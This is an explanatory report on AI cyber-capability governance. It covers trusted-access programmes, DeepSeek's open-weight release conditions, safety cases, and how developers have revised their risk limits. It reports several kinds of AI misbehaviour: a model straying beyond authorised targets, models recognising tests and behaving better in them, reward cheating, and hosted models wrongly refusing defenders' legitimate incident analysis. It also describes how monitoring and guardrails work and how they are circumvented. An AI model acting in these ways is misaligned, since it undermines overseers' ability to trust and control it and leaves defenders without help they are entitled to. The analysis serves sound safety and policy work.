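OpenAI held back Astra's full cyber functions, then on 5 November released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training in security work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Someone who gets past Astra's refusals therefore still lacks some of GPT-6 Cyber's ability. A thief with Astra's weights could try to train the missing ability into the model, but would need expertise, data and computing power. The drawback of this protection is that OpenAI has a second model to test and guard.

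Google restricted both what Argon can do and who can use it, so a criminal who steals an expert's account still faces refusals. The expert faces them too, but may need a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious.

OpenAI widened access to its cyber models in stages. The Indian Express reported that only select customers got GPT-6 Cyber on the first day, and that the rest of the approved customers in that tier would get it over the coming weeks. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it had rated High rather than Critical, to the whole tier. Giving the newest model to a few customers first is sensible, because the developer can learn from their use before more people get access. But a developer should widen access when it has evidence that the safeguards are working, not after a set number of weeks. For example, it might require 1,000 hours of customer use without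 a serious violation.

### How developers vet and watch users

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it was preparing a trusted access programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The best score by OpenAI's models on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and the company expected some later models to reach its High level.

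By August 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak programme had two tiers. The company's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue as a starting point for most defenders. Blue members use general-purpose models to find flaws, review code, analyse malware, respond to attacks and check patches. Red members also get models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security, which they can use to run authorised penetration tests and develop exploits.

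Accounts of Blue's restrictions conflict. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Blue members get GPT-5.6 Sol "without its system-level cyber guardrails". OpenAI says Blue has "safeguards tailored to authorized defensive security work", and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* also describes system-level safeguards. OpenAI's account is more likely correct because Blue members have complained about the limits they still face.

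An approved account can cause harm in several ways, and OpenAI has different controls for each:

- **A false identity.** OpenAI verifies applicants, and it added further identity and account security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber.
- **A stolen key.** By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must come from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. A thief who copies the key to another computer can't use it there, but one who has broken into the customer's network may be able to.
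- **An unauthorised target.** OpenAI monitors whether the model's actions match what the user has authorised. Requests that involve high-risk behaviour also lead to more frequent check-ins with OpenAI.
- **An extremely harmful request.** OpenAI limits requests that could severely damage critical infrastructure or essential services, even when they come from approved customers.

Monitoring for unauthorised targets works well when the model strays outside the task, as Astra did in AISI's simulation. It works less well against a dishonest customer, who could claim that a hospital had agreed to a test. OpenAI could ask the customer to prove the agreement, for instance by having the hospital place a code from OpenAI on its server. That check wouldn't work for research on open-source software, which anyone may examine without permission.

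Security firms also have reason to dislike monitoring, because their requests can reveal clients' unpatched flaws. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI lets Daybreak customers keep their usage out of its training data. This gives them some privacy while still letting OpenAI watch for misuse.

Organizations can benefit from trusted access without applying for it. In June 2026, OpenAI began letting approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A hospital with no security researchers can then pay a vendor to look for flaws. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes this as use "within trusted, governed engagements". The hospital doesn't need an OpenAI account, so there is one fewer account to steal. However, OpenAI has to rely on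 the vendor to check that its clients own the systems they want tested.

Approval alone doesn't make a customer safe. Suppose 5,000 people apply to a programme and 50 of them are attackers. The vetting stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly rejects 10% of the defenders, so it admits 5 attackers and 4,455 defenders and turns away 495 defenders. If thieves take over 0.5% of the approved accounts each year, they gain about 22 accounts a year, more than four times as many as attackers got by applying.

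In this example, vetting that stopped 95% of attackers would keep out two or three more of them and would probably reject more defenders. Halving the rate of account theft would prevent 11 thefts without rejecting anyone. A developer with a programme this large should therefore spend more on account security than on stricter vetting. The figures would be different for a programme with 20 named partners, where even one dishonest partner would matter more than the one account theft it could expect every ten years.

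Skilled organisations lose keys too, as METR did. A developer that treats a customer's technical skill as proof that the customer's account is secure will underestimate the risk of trusted access.

### Downloadable weights and DeepSeek's conditions

A developer that publishes weights gives up all these controls, so it has to decide in advance which models are safe without them. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for making that decision. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice lists much the same four risks.

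In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with other developers' models and assigns it to one of three levels. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* also describes the conditions.

| Level | The model's ability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek analyses the model against its "red lines" for risk, applies strict safeguards, tests the model without guardrails and considers a staged release; its ethics committee must approve |
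| L3 | At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek must also show a sufficient safety margin between the residual risk and the red line, and record its reasons internally; its ethics committee must approve |

DeepSeek assesses the hosted service and the downloadable weights separately. It turns off the service's guardrails to test every model it plans to publish. A developer that tested only its hosted service could get an excellent result and then publish weights that are far more dangerous.

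Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, found that the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was substantially safer than the April version. But it warned that the improvements relied on safeguards that malicious users with enough technical knowledge could get around, according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation and promised not to change or veto its conclusions. The warning makes that promise more believable, because a company that controlled the report might have removed it.

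The three levels are a test of marginal risk, so they share its "boiling frog" problem. If a rival publishes a model that can break into hospitals, DeepSeek can treat a slightly weaker model as L1 and publish it after ordinary safety tests. Each stronger release by anyone then allows a more capable model to count as L1. Red lines could prevent this if they describe a fixed amount of harm, but DeepSeek requires an analysis against them only for models at L2 or above.

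DeepSeek also distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that tends to do so. The distinction is useful for a hosted service, where the developer controls how the model behaves. A low tendency to deceive offers much less protection once the weights are public, because a user can train a well-behaved model to deceive. DeepSeek should therefore base its estimates of misuse risk from published weights much more on what a model can do than on how it tends to behave.

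The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, legal, policy and product, and it can invite outside experts. Involving several departments makes it harder for one executive to push a release through. But all the permanent members seem to work for DeepSeek, some of them in teams that want the product to succeed. The company also promises only an internal record of its reasons for publishing an L3 model. If outsiders could read a version of that record, they could judge whether the safety margin was "sufficient".

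Other Chinese developers have reduced what their models can do before publishing them. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI still released GLM-5.3 with open weights, but first carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, which protects against misuse but means customers have to pay someone to host it.

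Removing an ability is a stronger safeguard than training a model to refuse, because a user who strips out the refusals can recover only what the model learned. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving material on cyberattacks out of training was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though "not perfect". An attacker could train the missing skills back in, perhaps by distilling another model. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs will also always have learned something about how to exploit them.

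These changes followed a proposal from China's Ministry of Commerce to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict foreign use of language models the government considers "world-leading". Developers can't limit downloads of published weights to one country, so if the ban takes effect, Chinese developers may have to weaken their strongest models or keep the weights private.

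The ban would reduce foreign attackers' access to new Chinese models, but protecting foreign victims may not be its main purpose. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the Asia-Pacific, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. A government that sees them this way might let its own agencies keep using a model it considers too dangerous to export.

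Some users value downloaded weights mainly because nobody can withdraw them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, builds on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's Sea-Lion builds on Qwen. Neither the Chinese developers nor their government can switch off the copies that Japan and Singapore already have. If the invented bank ran a downloaded model, it wouldn't need the rule that it must be able to work for five days without its hosted one.

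### Whether restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers

Many defenders say hosted models refuse too much of their work. The Vanguard USA reported that some security researchers say even Blue leaves them behind attackers who use open-weight models. Axios also reported that models often refuse defenders' requests, but it gave no figure, so it is hard to tell how much of their work the refusals prevent.

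The best evidence for the complaint comes from the attack on Hugging Face. When the company investigated the break-in, advanced hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked its attempts to analyze the attackers' code. CBS News reports that their guardrails misclassified this work as an attempted exploit. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. OpenAI had reduced refusals in the attacking models, so safeguards hindered the victim's investigation without preventing the attack.

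This is one case, but any trusted access programme could have the same weakness, because a company in the middle of an attack can't wait while a developer checks its application. Developers should approve likely victims, such as hospitals and major software platforms, before they need help, and keep someone on call who can lift a mistaken block within minutes.

There is also good evidence that attackers use downloadable models. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. The count doesn't show how many of those attacks would have failed without the model. But the hackers evidently found it useful, and OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't have stopped them from using it by refusing to help them.

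In a July 2026 letter to policymakers, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, opposed a ban on open-weight models. They accepted that these models carry real risks, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. Trusted access could meet that need without published weights. Google later withheld Argon from the public, which is consistent with the letter because a company can oppose a government ban and still decide not to publish a particular model.

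OpenAI replies to the defenders that its programme gives them a head start. It says they have a "narrowing window" and that it wants to give them its best tools "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". A head start can help people who never join the programme. Once Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox and users install the update, no attacker can use that flaw against them, whichever model the attacker has. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

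The head start is worth less to organisations that are slow to install updates, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Much of the evidence for the benefits comes from OpenAI. International Business Times notes that independent verification of GPT-6 Cyber's results is limited, although Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, confirmed that the model found serious flaws earlier AI models had missed.

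Those who worry about admitting too many users also have evidence. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tested OpenAI's Red models in a controlled lab. Its chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, said the company put a model on a mock power plant network and "told it almost nothing". The model worked out which machines ran the plant, then found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that cut the power during a fault. Dragos could use those results to protect real plants, but someone who stole its account could use them to attack one.

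OpenAI recommends that customers isolate the model, review its actions and have a person oversee high-risk work. These are sensible precautions against the model's own mistakes, but a dishonest customer or a thief won't follow them. For such users, the developer has to rely on the controls it runs itself.

A developer can settle part of this dispute by removing the refusals from the strongest downloadable model and testing it on the tasks that defenders complain the hosted service blocks. If the model can do a task, blocking that task on the hosted service gives victims little protection, and the developer should relax the block, at least for vetted users. If it can't, the block still keeps attackers from getting a capability they lack.

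For example, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target. If the best downloadable model scored 31%, OpenAI would have little reason to keep GPT-5.6 Cyber from Blue members, but a good reason to keep GPT-6 Cyber in the Red tier. It should be slower to offer GPT-5.6 Cyber to the general public, because anyone can open an account, while many amateur criminals lack the hardware and skill to run a large downloaded model.

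## How safety cases relate to risk appetite

Once a developer decides which abilities to offer and to whom, it has to show that the release stays within its risk tolerance. Nuclear operators, railways and offshore oil companies do this with a safety case. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

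A company's risk appetite sets out how much harm it will accept across everything it does. A safety case is an argument that the risk from one system, used in one way, is below a limit somebody has already chosen.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top claim, which must be true for the system to be safe enough. The arguments break it into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence for these smaller claims comes from test results, expert consultations and outside reports. The scope is the setting the case covers, including the model, who can use it, which safeguards are on and what the developer assumes.

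The top claim in a safety case has to be about an outcome. "We tested the model with the best available methods" describes a process, and a model tested that way can still be dangerous. Reviewers also start by assuming that the system is unsafe. If they find a gap in the argument, the developer has to fill it, even if the reviewers haven't shown that it would lead to harm.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The case relies on an inability argument, meaning that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. In the sketch, experts agree on which abilities would make the model dangerous, and tests show that the model lacks them. The developer of the flaw-finding model can't make this argument because its model can already find and exploit flaws, so the developer has to argue that its safeguards work.

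### A case for the flaw-finding model

Suppose the developer wants to offer the model to vetted security teams. Its board has set the two limits in the invented appetite statement. The yearly chance that anyone steals the weights may be at most 0.5%, and all the company's releases together may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack costing outsiders over $1 billion. Older releases already add 0.2 points.

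The setting is a hosted service for 500 vetted teams over six months, with monitoring on and the weights stored at three sites. The top claim, that both limits hold in this setting, depends on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers control at most 5 of the 500 accounts at any time | Hired impostors failed to get approval; login records show few account thefts | A flaw in the login system that exposes every account at once |
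| Monitoring stops a hostile user before a major attack | Skilled testers with approved accounts failed for two weeks | An attack that looks like an ordinary security test |
| The model leaves alone any target its user hasn't authorised | Company and outside tests on simulated networks | The model recognises the tests and behaves better in them |
| Nobody steals the weights; the chance is at most 0.5% a year | Outside testers failed to extract a harmless file stored with the weights | A dishonest administrator, or a state that makes the theft a priority |

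Analysts estimate that if the first three claims are true, the release adds 0.1 points, bringing the total to 0.3. This estimate is part of the argument, so the safety case has to explain and defend it too.

The claim about theft is the hardest to support. Nobody can prove that thieves will fail, so the claim has to be about their chance of success. If the developer expects two serious attempts a year, each must have at most about a 0.25% chance of success to keep the yearly chance of theft at 0.5%. By the rule for clean test results, outside testers would have to try and fail about 1,200 times to show this directly.

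The developer needs far fewer trials if it tests each step of an attack separately. A thief has to take over an employee's account, use it to reach the stored weights, and copy them before anyone notices. If the chances of success at these steps are at most 10%, 10% and 25%, the chance of completing all three is at most 0.25%. About 30 failed trials support each 10% figure and 11 support the 25% figure, so roughly 70 are enough. For the later steps, the testers need whatever a successful thief would already have, such as a working employee account.

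This argument fails if one administrator's password gets a thief through all three steps, or if the testers are less skilled than the thieves, so the case needs evidence on both points. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety case for claiming that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks and citing evidence, but giving no argument that connects the two. A developer would make the same mistake by listing the testers' failure beside the theft claim without explaining how one supports the other.

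### How the tolerance enters the case

Anthropic has written that a safety case should ideally end in "a bound on the probability of catastrophe" from training or deploying a system. The risk tolerance sets that bound. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in 10 million or higher.

A limit can be set without using a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A developer could similarly require that no single stolen password exposes the weights. Reviewers can check such a rule by examining the system, without estimating how often thieves will try.

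The main policies of Anthropic and OpenAI describe acceptable risk in words. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases can still help, because they suit claims that require judgement, such as whether safeguards are "sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk". The case also has to justify the policy. A developer that shows its model is below its capability thresholds must also explain why models below those thresholds are safe enough to release.

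Using safety cases would improve on most current practice. But if nobody has set a limit on risk beforehand, the people who write the safety case also decide what "unacceptable" means, so the board should set a numerical limit first.

| | Risk appetite and tolerances | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets or writes it | Management drafts it and the board agrees; a regulator may set some limits | The developer's staff write it, separate reviewers check it, and leaders or a regulator decide |
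| What it is about | All the organisation's risks, including lost revenue and harm from withholding a model | One system in one setting |
| What it needs | A value judgement, informed by estimates of harm and benefit | Evidence, and an argument that connects it to the limit |
| Who can challenge it | Directors, regulators and people who would bear the harm | Reviewers, regulators and outside testers with enough access to find a flaw |
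| What happens on failure | If a risk exceeds its limit, the owner reports it, and the company reduces the risk or asks the board to reconsider | The developer treats the system as unsafe in that setting until it repairs the case |

A hospital that doesn't know how a classifier works can still object to the 0.5-point limit, and a security engineer can show that the theft claim is false without having an opinion about the limit. Both need to see what they are challenging, but Buhl and colleagues note that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret. A developer could publish its limits, its claims and its confidence in each, and show the detailed evidence only to reviewers.

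### When the case and the board disagree

The board can decline to release a model even if its safety case is sound. In the example, the release would bring the total added risk to 0.3 points and leave 0.2 for everything else. If the company expects to finish a better defensive model in four months, and that model would use 0.3 points, the board might hold back this release to leave room for it. The board might also decline because of a legal or commercial risk that the safety case didn't cover.

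The opposite disagreement, in which the board wants to release the model but reviewers reject the theft claim, is more dangerous. The reviewers may have found too little evidence, in which case the developer can run more tests. Or they may have found good evidence that the chance of theft is 1%. More tests won't change that, so the developer has to improve its security, perhaps by keeping fewer copies of the weights.

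The board could instead raise its limit to 1%. The top claim would then be true, but the weights would be no safer. Feakins and colleagues explain that in established safety practice a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. UK owners make this choice under the ALARP principle. In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, however, a regulator has to approve the safety case before licensing a facility. An AI company's board usually has no such check. If it wants a higher limit, it should set one openly and explain why before anyone rewrites the safety case.

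A safety case can also succeed while leaving out most of the risk. In the worked example, a case about hosted use could be entirely correct and still cover less than a tenth of the expected harm, because the rest came from theft. This gap is easy to overlook if the developer lists "the weights remain secure" as an assumption, since assumptions don't require evidence.

Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to combine them. This separation can lead safety reviewers to assume that somebody else has dealt with theft, which is a problem for a model that thieves want, though not for a machine that mostly fails by accident. Since holding a model and releasing it are separate decisions, a developer should write a case for each. The holding case must be ready before training produces weights worth stealing and remain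 valid for as long as any copy exists. The release case can then refer to it.

### How confident the developer must be

A developer needs a confidence threshold as well as a risk tolerance. The tolerance is the largest risk it will accept, and the threshold is how sure it must be that the actual risk is no larger. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case should explain how confident the developer is in each claim and in the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues list confidence assessment among the characteristic features of safety cases in other industries.

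Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each of its four claims, and the top claim needs all of them. If the claims are independent, its confidence that all four are true is:

**0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81**

When a safety case depends on four claims, each marked 95%, there is almost a one in five chance that at least one claim is wrong. An executive who sees those figures may assume that the conclusion is also 95% certain. To reach 95% overall, the developer would need about 98.7% confidence in each claim. With ten claims at 95%, overall confidence would be about 60%.

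The 81% figure assumes that the four claims are independent, which they may not be. Overall confidence would be 95% if the claims could only all fail together, and 80% if no two could ever fail together, so 81% is close to the worst case. A shared weakness can raise the overall figure, but it also means that a single fault, such as one in a monitoring system that all four claims rely on, could defeat every safeguard at once.

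A developer can be more confident in a claim when either of two independent arguments would be enough to establish it. If the developer is 80% confident in each argument, its confidence in the claim is 96%. For example, it could try to show both that monitoring would catch a hostile user and that the model can't complete a major attack without help the user doesn't have.

The required confidence depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 0.3% if the theft argument is sound, but 5% if it isn't. At 95% confidence, the overall chance is:

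**0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.54%**

This exceeds the 0.5% limit, even though the argument's own estimate of the chance of theft is well below that limit. The developer would need about 96% confidence to comply.

A safety case has to show much more when the risk limit is very low. Buhl and colleagues give a sample limit of one in 10 million a year. A developer's argument might imply a chance of one in 100 million, a tenth of that limit. But if the developer is 95% confident in the argument, and the chance would be one in 1,000 if it were wrong, the overall chance is about one in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A top claim with so low a limit is hard to believe unless the developer can also show that a mistake would have mild consequences.

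These confidence figures are judgements, and the people who make them may want the launch to go ahead. Reviewers can compare the figures with the team's record. If 6 of 40 earlier claims given 95% confidence proved false, the team was right 85% of the time, and the board should discount the team's next figures.

### Objections from safety engineers and AI researchers

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think safety cases could help with advanced AI, but they object that AI researchers have borrowed the method's name and prestige and left out much of its substance. Engineers in established industries start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write about cases for a finished model, in which developers argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous.

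They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that successful test flights are only one part of the evidence. For an AI developer, those earlier decisions include what material to leave out of the training data. A safety case written just before launch comes too late to influence them. It can easily become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision somebody has already made.

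This criticism also weakens the main reason for using safety cases in AI, which is their record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI developers can't cite that record as support unless they adopt the practices that made the method work there. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the record includes little empirical evidence that safety cases work, partly because the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but critics say they can give false assurance because a good one is very difficult to write or review.

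Buhl and colleagues' proposal is broader than the criticism might suggest. They use release as their main example, but they also suggest using safety cases to decide whether to start a training run and to manage risk throughout a system's life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but object that it is brief, so the two groups differ more in emphasis than in principle. The difference matters for theft, because thieves may have had months to steal the weights before anyone writes a safety case for release.

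In Feakins and colleagues' own example, the top goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They divide this into two dangers: a model that hides its real aims, and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. These controls cover much more of a model's life than tests before launch do. But the top goal contains no number, so a board couldn't tell whether a 0.5% chance of catastrophe would meet it. Buhl and colleagues' sketch is better on this point.

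Other critics doubt the whole approach. Greenblatt, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems act as people intend), argues that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. This only partly answers the objection, because a team whose job is to argue that a model is safe still has a reason to look harder for reassuring evidence than for bad news.

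One remedy is to have somebody else write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and to review the two together. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Developers should find out why the ministry rejected them. But a written counterargument seems especially valuable when the danger comes from attackers, because writing it requires somebody to think about the system as an attacker would.

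Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer needs only one compelling safety case before "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable reading of the ministry's rules, because military engineers keep reassessing equipment until they take it out of service. Such reassessment is good practice in defence, but an AI developer could still stop testing if nobody required it to continue.

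### Whether a case can keep up with the model

Anthropic expects that a full safety case could easily be hundreds of pages long. AI developers may have little time to write one. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its predecessor was less than a month old, as thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Buhl and colleagues deal with change by giving a safety case an expiry condition. Their sketch allows for a year of improvement from better prompts and tools, and for some further training. If the model improves beyond that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. They also argue that safety cases adapt to new technology more easily than detailed rules do, because a developer can choose tests and safeguards that suit the system. However, reviewers have to use more judgement, and they may sometimes pass an inadequate case.

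For a system that attackers target, the expiry conditions should also cover events outside the company. A newly discovered flaw in the storage software, or a state's successful attack on a rival developer, could suddenly invalidate the theft claim even if the model has not changed.

A developer can save time by reusing parts of an old safety case. The claim about vetting may hold for the next model if the customers and checks stay the same. The claim about theft needs closer review, because a more capable model may attract stronger thieves to the same storage. If reviewers can't finish before the next model is ready, the developer can release models less often. OpenAI accepts such delays and says its new safety requirements slow its releases.

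### OpenAI's plan for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores for its results. Ideally, OpenAI says, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal it calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

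OpenAI also published initial guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures:

- Staff and AI agents check the training data, so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating.
- Developers track whether models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- Teams repeatedly attack the isolated training environment, using partly trained versions of the model.
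- Monitors can alert a person on call and pause a run automatically.
- Developers keep records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

According to thezvi, the guidelines also call for written dissents, and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. A required dissent gives some of the benefit of a risk case without replacing the safety case. Thezvi also wants the board and technical staff to be able to block a run, since the three approvers all come from senior management. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This is sensible, because a stopped attempt shows that the model's training failed and only the containment worked.

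Thezvi calls the list of guidelines good but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Buhl and colleagues' definition supports him, because a list of good practices isn't an argument about outcomes. To turn the guidelines into a safety case, OpenAI would have to state how much risk a training run may carry and explain why following them would keep the risk below that level.

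The plan partly answers the York researchers' criticism because it requires evidence while developers can still change the model. However, it covers only reinforcement learning and excludes internal use and public release. The technical measures also mainly concern a model that misbehaves. A stronger perimeter may also keep thieves out, but a developer would still need a separate claim about theft.

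By November OpenAI had extended its reviews to later stages, and it said the protections it relies on change between stages. During training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and it now thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access. As more people use the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the product. A safety case for one stage therefore can't simply carry over to the next.

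OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that outsiders help set the limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want common standards that would require companies to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. They think society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Society would then set the risk appetite and each company would have to make the safety case, which is better than letting one company do both. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

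It also depends on a measure of ability that outsiders can trust. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into networks while its perplexity stayed the same. A developer of cyber-capable models would need a hacking test to determine when a new safety case was due.

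## How limits have been enforced, revised and waived

A limit reduces risk only if a company keeps to it when that means delaying a valuable model. Anthropic and OpenAI have each faced this choice several times. The table lists the main cases and, for each, the cause that best fits the evidence.

| Date | Decision | Written limit involved | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic doubles the time allowed between tests | Yes, a three-month deadline | It had missed the deadline |
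| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Yes, ASL-3 | Unclear, but the standard was about to apply |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Yes, the pledge | Competition, by its own account |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and much of its work on Astra | Yes, the Critical cyber threshold | The threshold and the Hugging Face incident |
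| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training for 11 days | No specific threshold | An incident |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An internal standard | Test results |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | A new internal standard | The company's own choice, perhaps with outside pressure |

### Limits that Anthropic loosened

Anthropic said in its first policy, from September 2023, that it would pause if it couldn't provide the stricter safeguards that a capability threshold required. In its post about a later rewrite of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company says it had hoped this rule would make staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. It thinks the rule worked for ASL-3, because the need to comply led it to build more accurate classifiers against chemical and biological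 misuse.

Anthropic also broke some of its rules in the first year. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the added risk minimal. The company deserves credit for disclosing a three-day delay, but it then loosened the deadline it had missed, extending the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't rush the tests.

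A change in May 2025 matters more for theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and called this a minor revision. It activated its ASL-3 protections later that month.

The main objection to this change is its timing. If Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard, it avoided a breach by changing the standard first. It could instead have disclosed the gap and delayed the model until the gap was closed. If Anthropic could have met the old standard, it had less reason to change it. The company later cited ASL-3 as evidence that one developer can adopt strict safeguards at reasonable cost, but this shows only that the narrower standard was feasible.

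Anthropic made the largest revision on 24 February 2026, when it dropped the pledge to pause. It gave three reasons: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone.

Biological risk is an example of the ambiguity Anthropic described. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

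Ambiguity is a good reason to improve the tests or add a safety margin, but a weak reason to drop the pledge to pause. Anthropic had already handled it cautiously by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. The case for dropping the pledge therefore rests mostly on the other two reasons.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. On 10 February the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the point at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If it had, Anthropic would have had to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risks from a model with aims of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement. This removed a condition that Anthropic had to meet, but outsiders lost less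 information than the change might suggest, because Anthropic had already started publishing sabotage risk reports on its strongest models and version 3.0 requires regular Risk Reports.

Some later revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Earlier that month, it had clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this added no new limit because any company can do that.

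### What critics and GovAI made of the change

In an assessment for GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had believed the pledge was binding and the company hadn't corrected them. The assessment gives their own views, not the organisation's. Their first reaction to the rewrite was also fairly negative. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because the pledge had made doing so more damaging to its reputation. A Risk Report that admits to a high risk and justifies the release anyway won't cause the same outcry.

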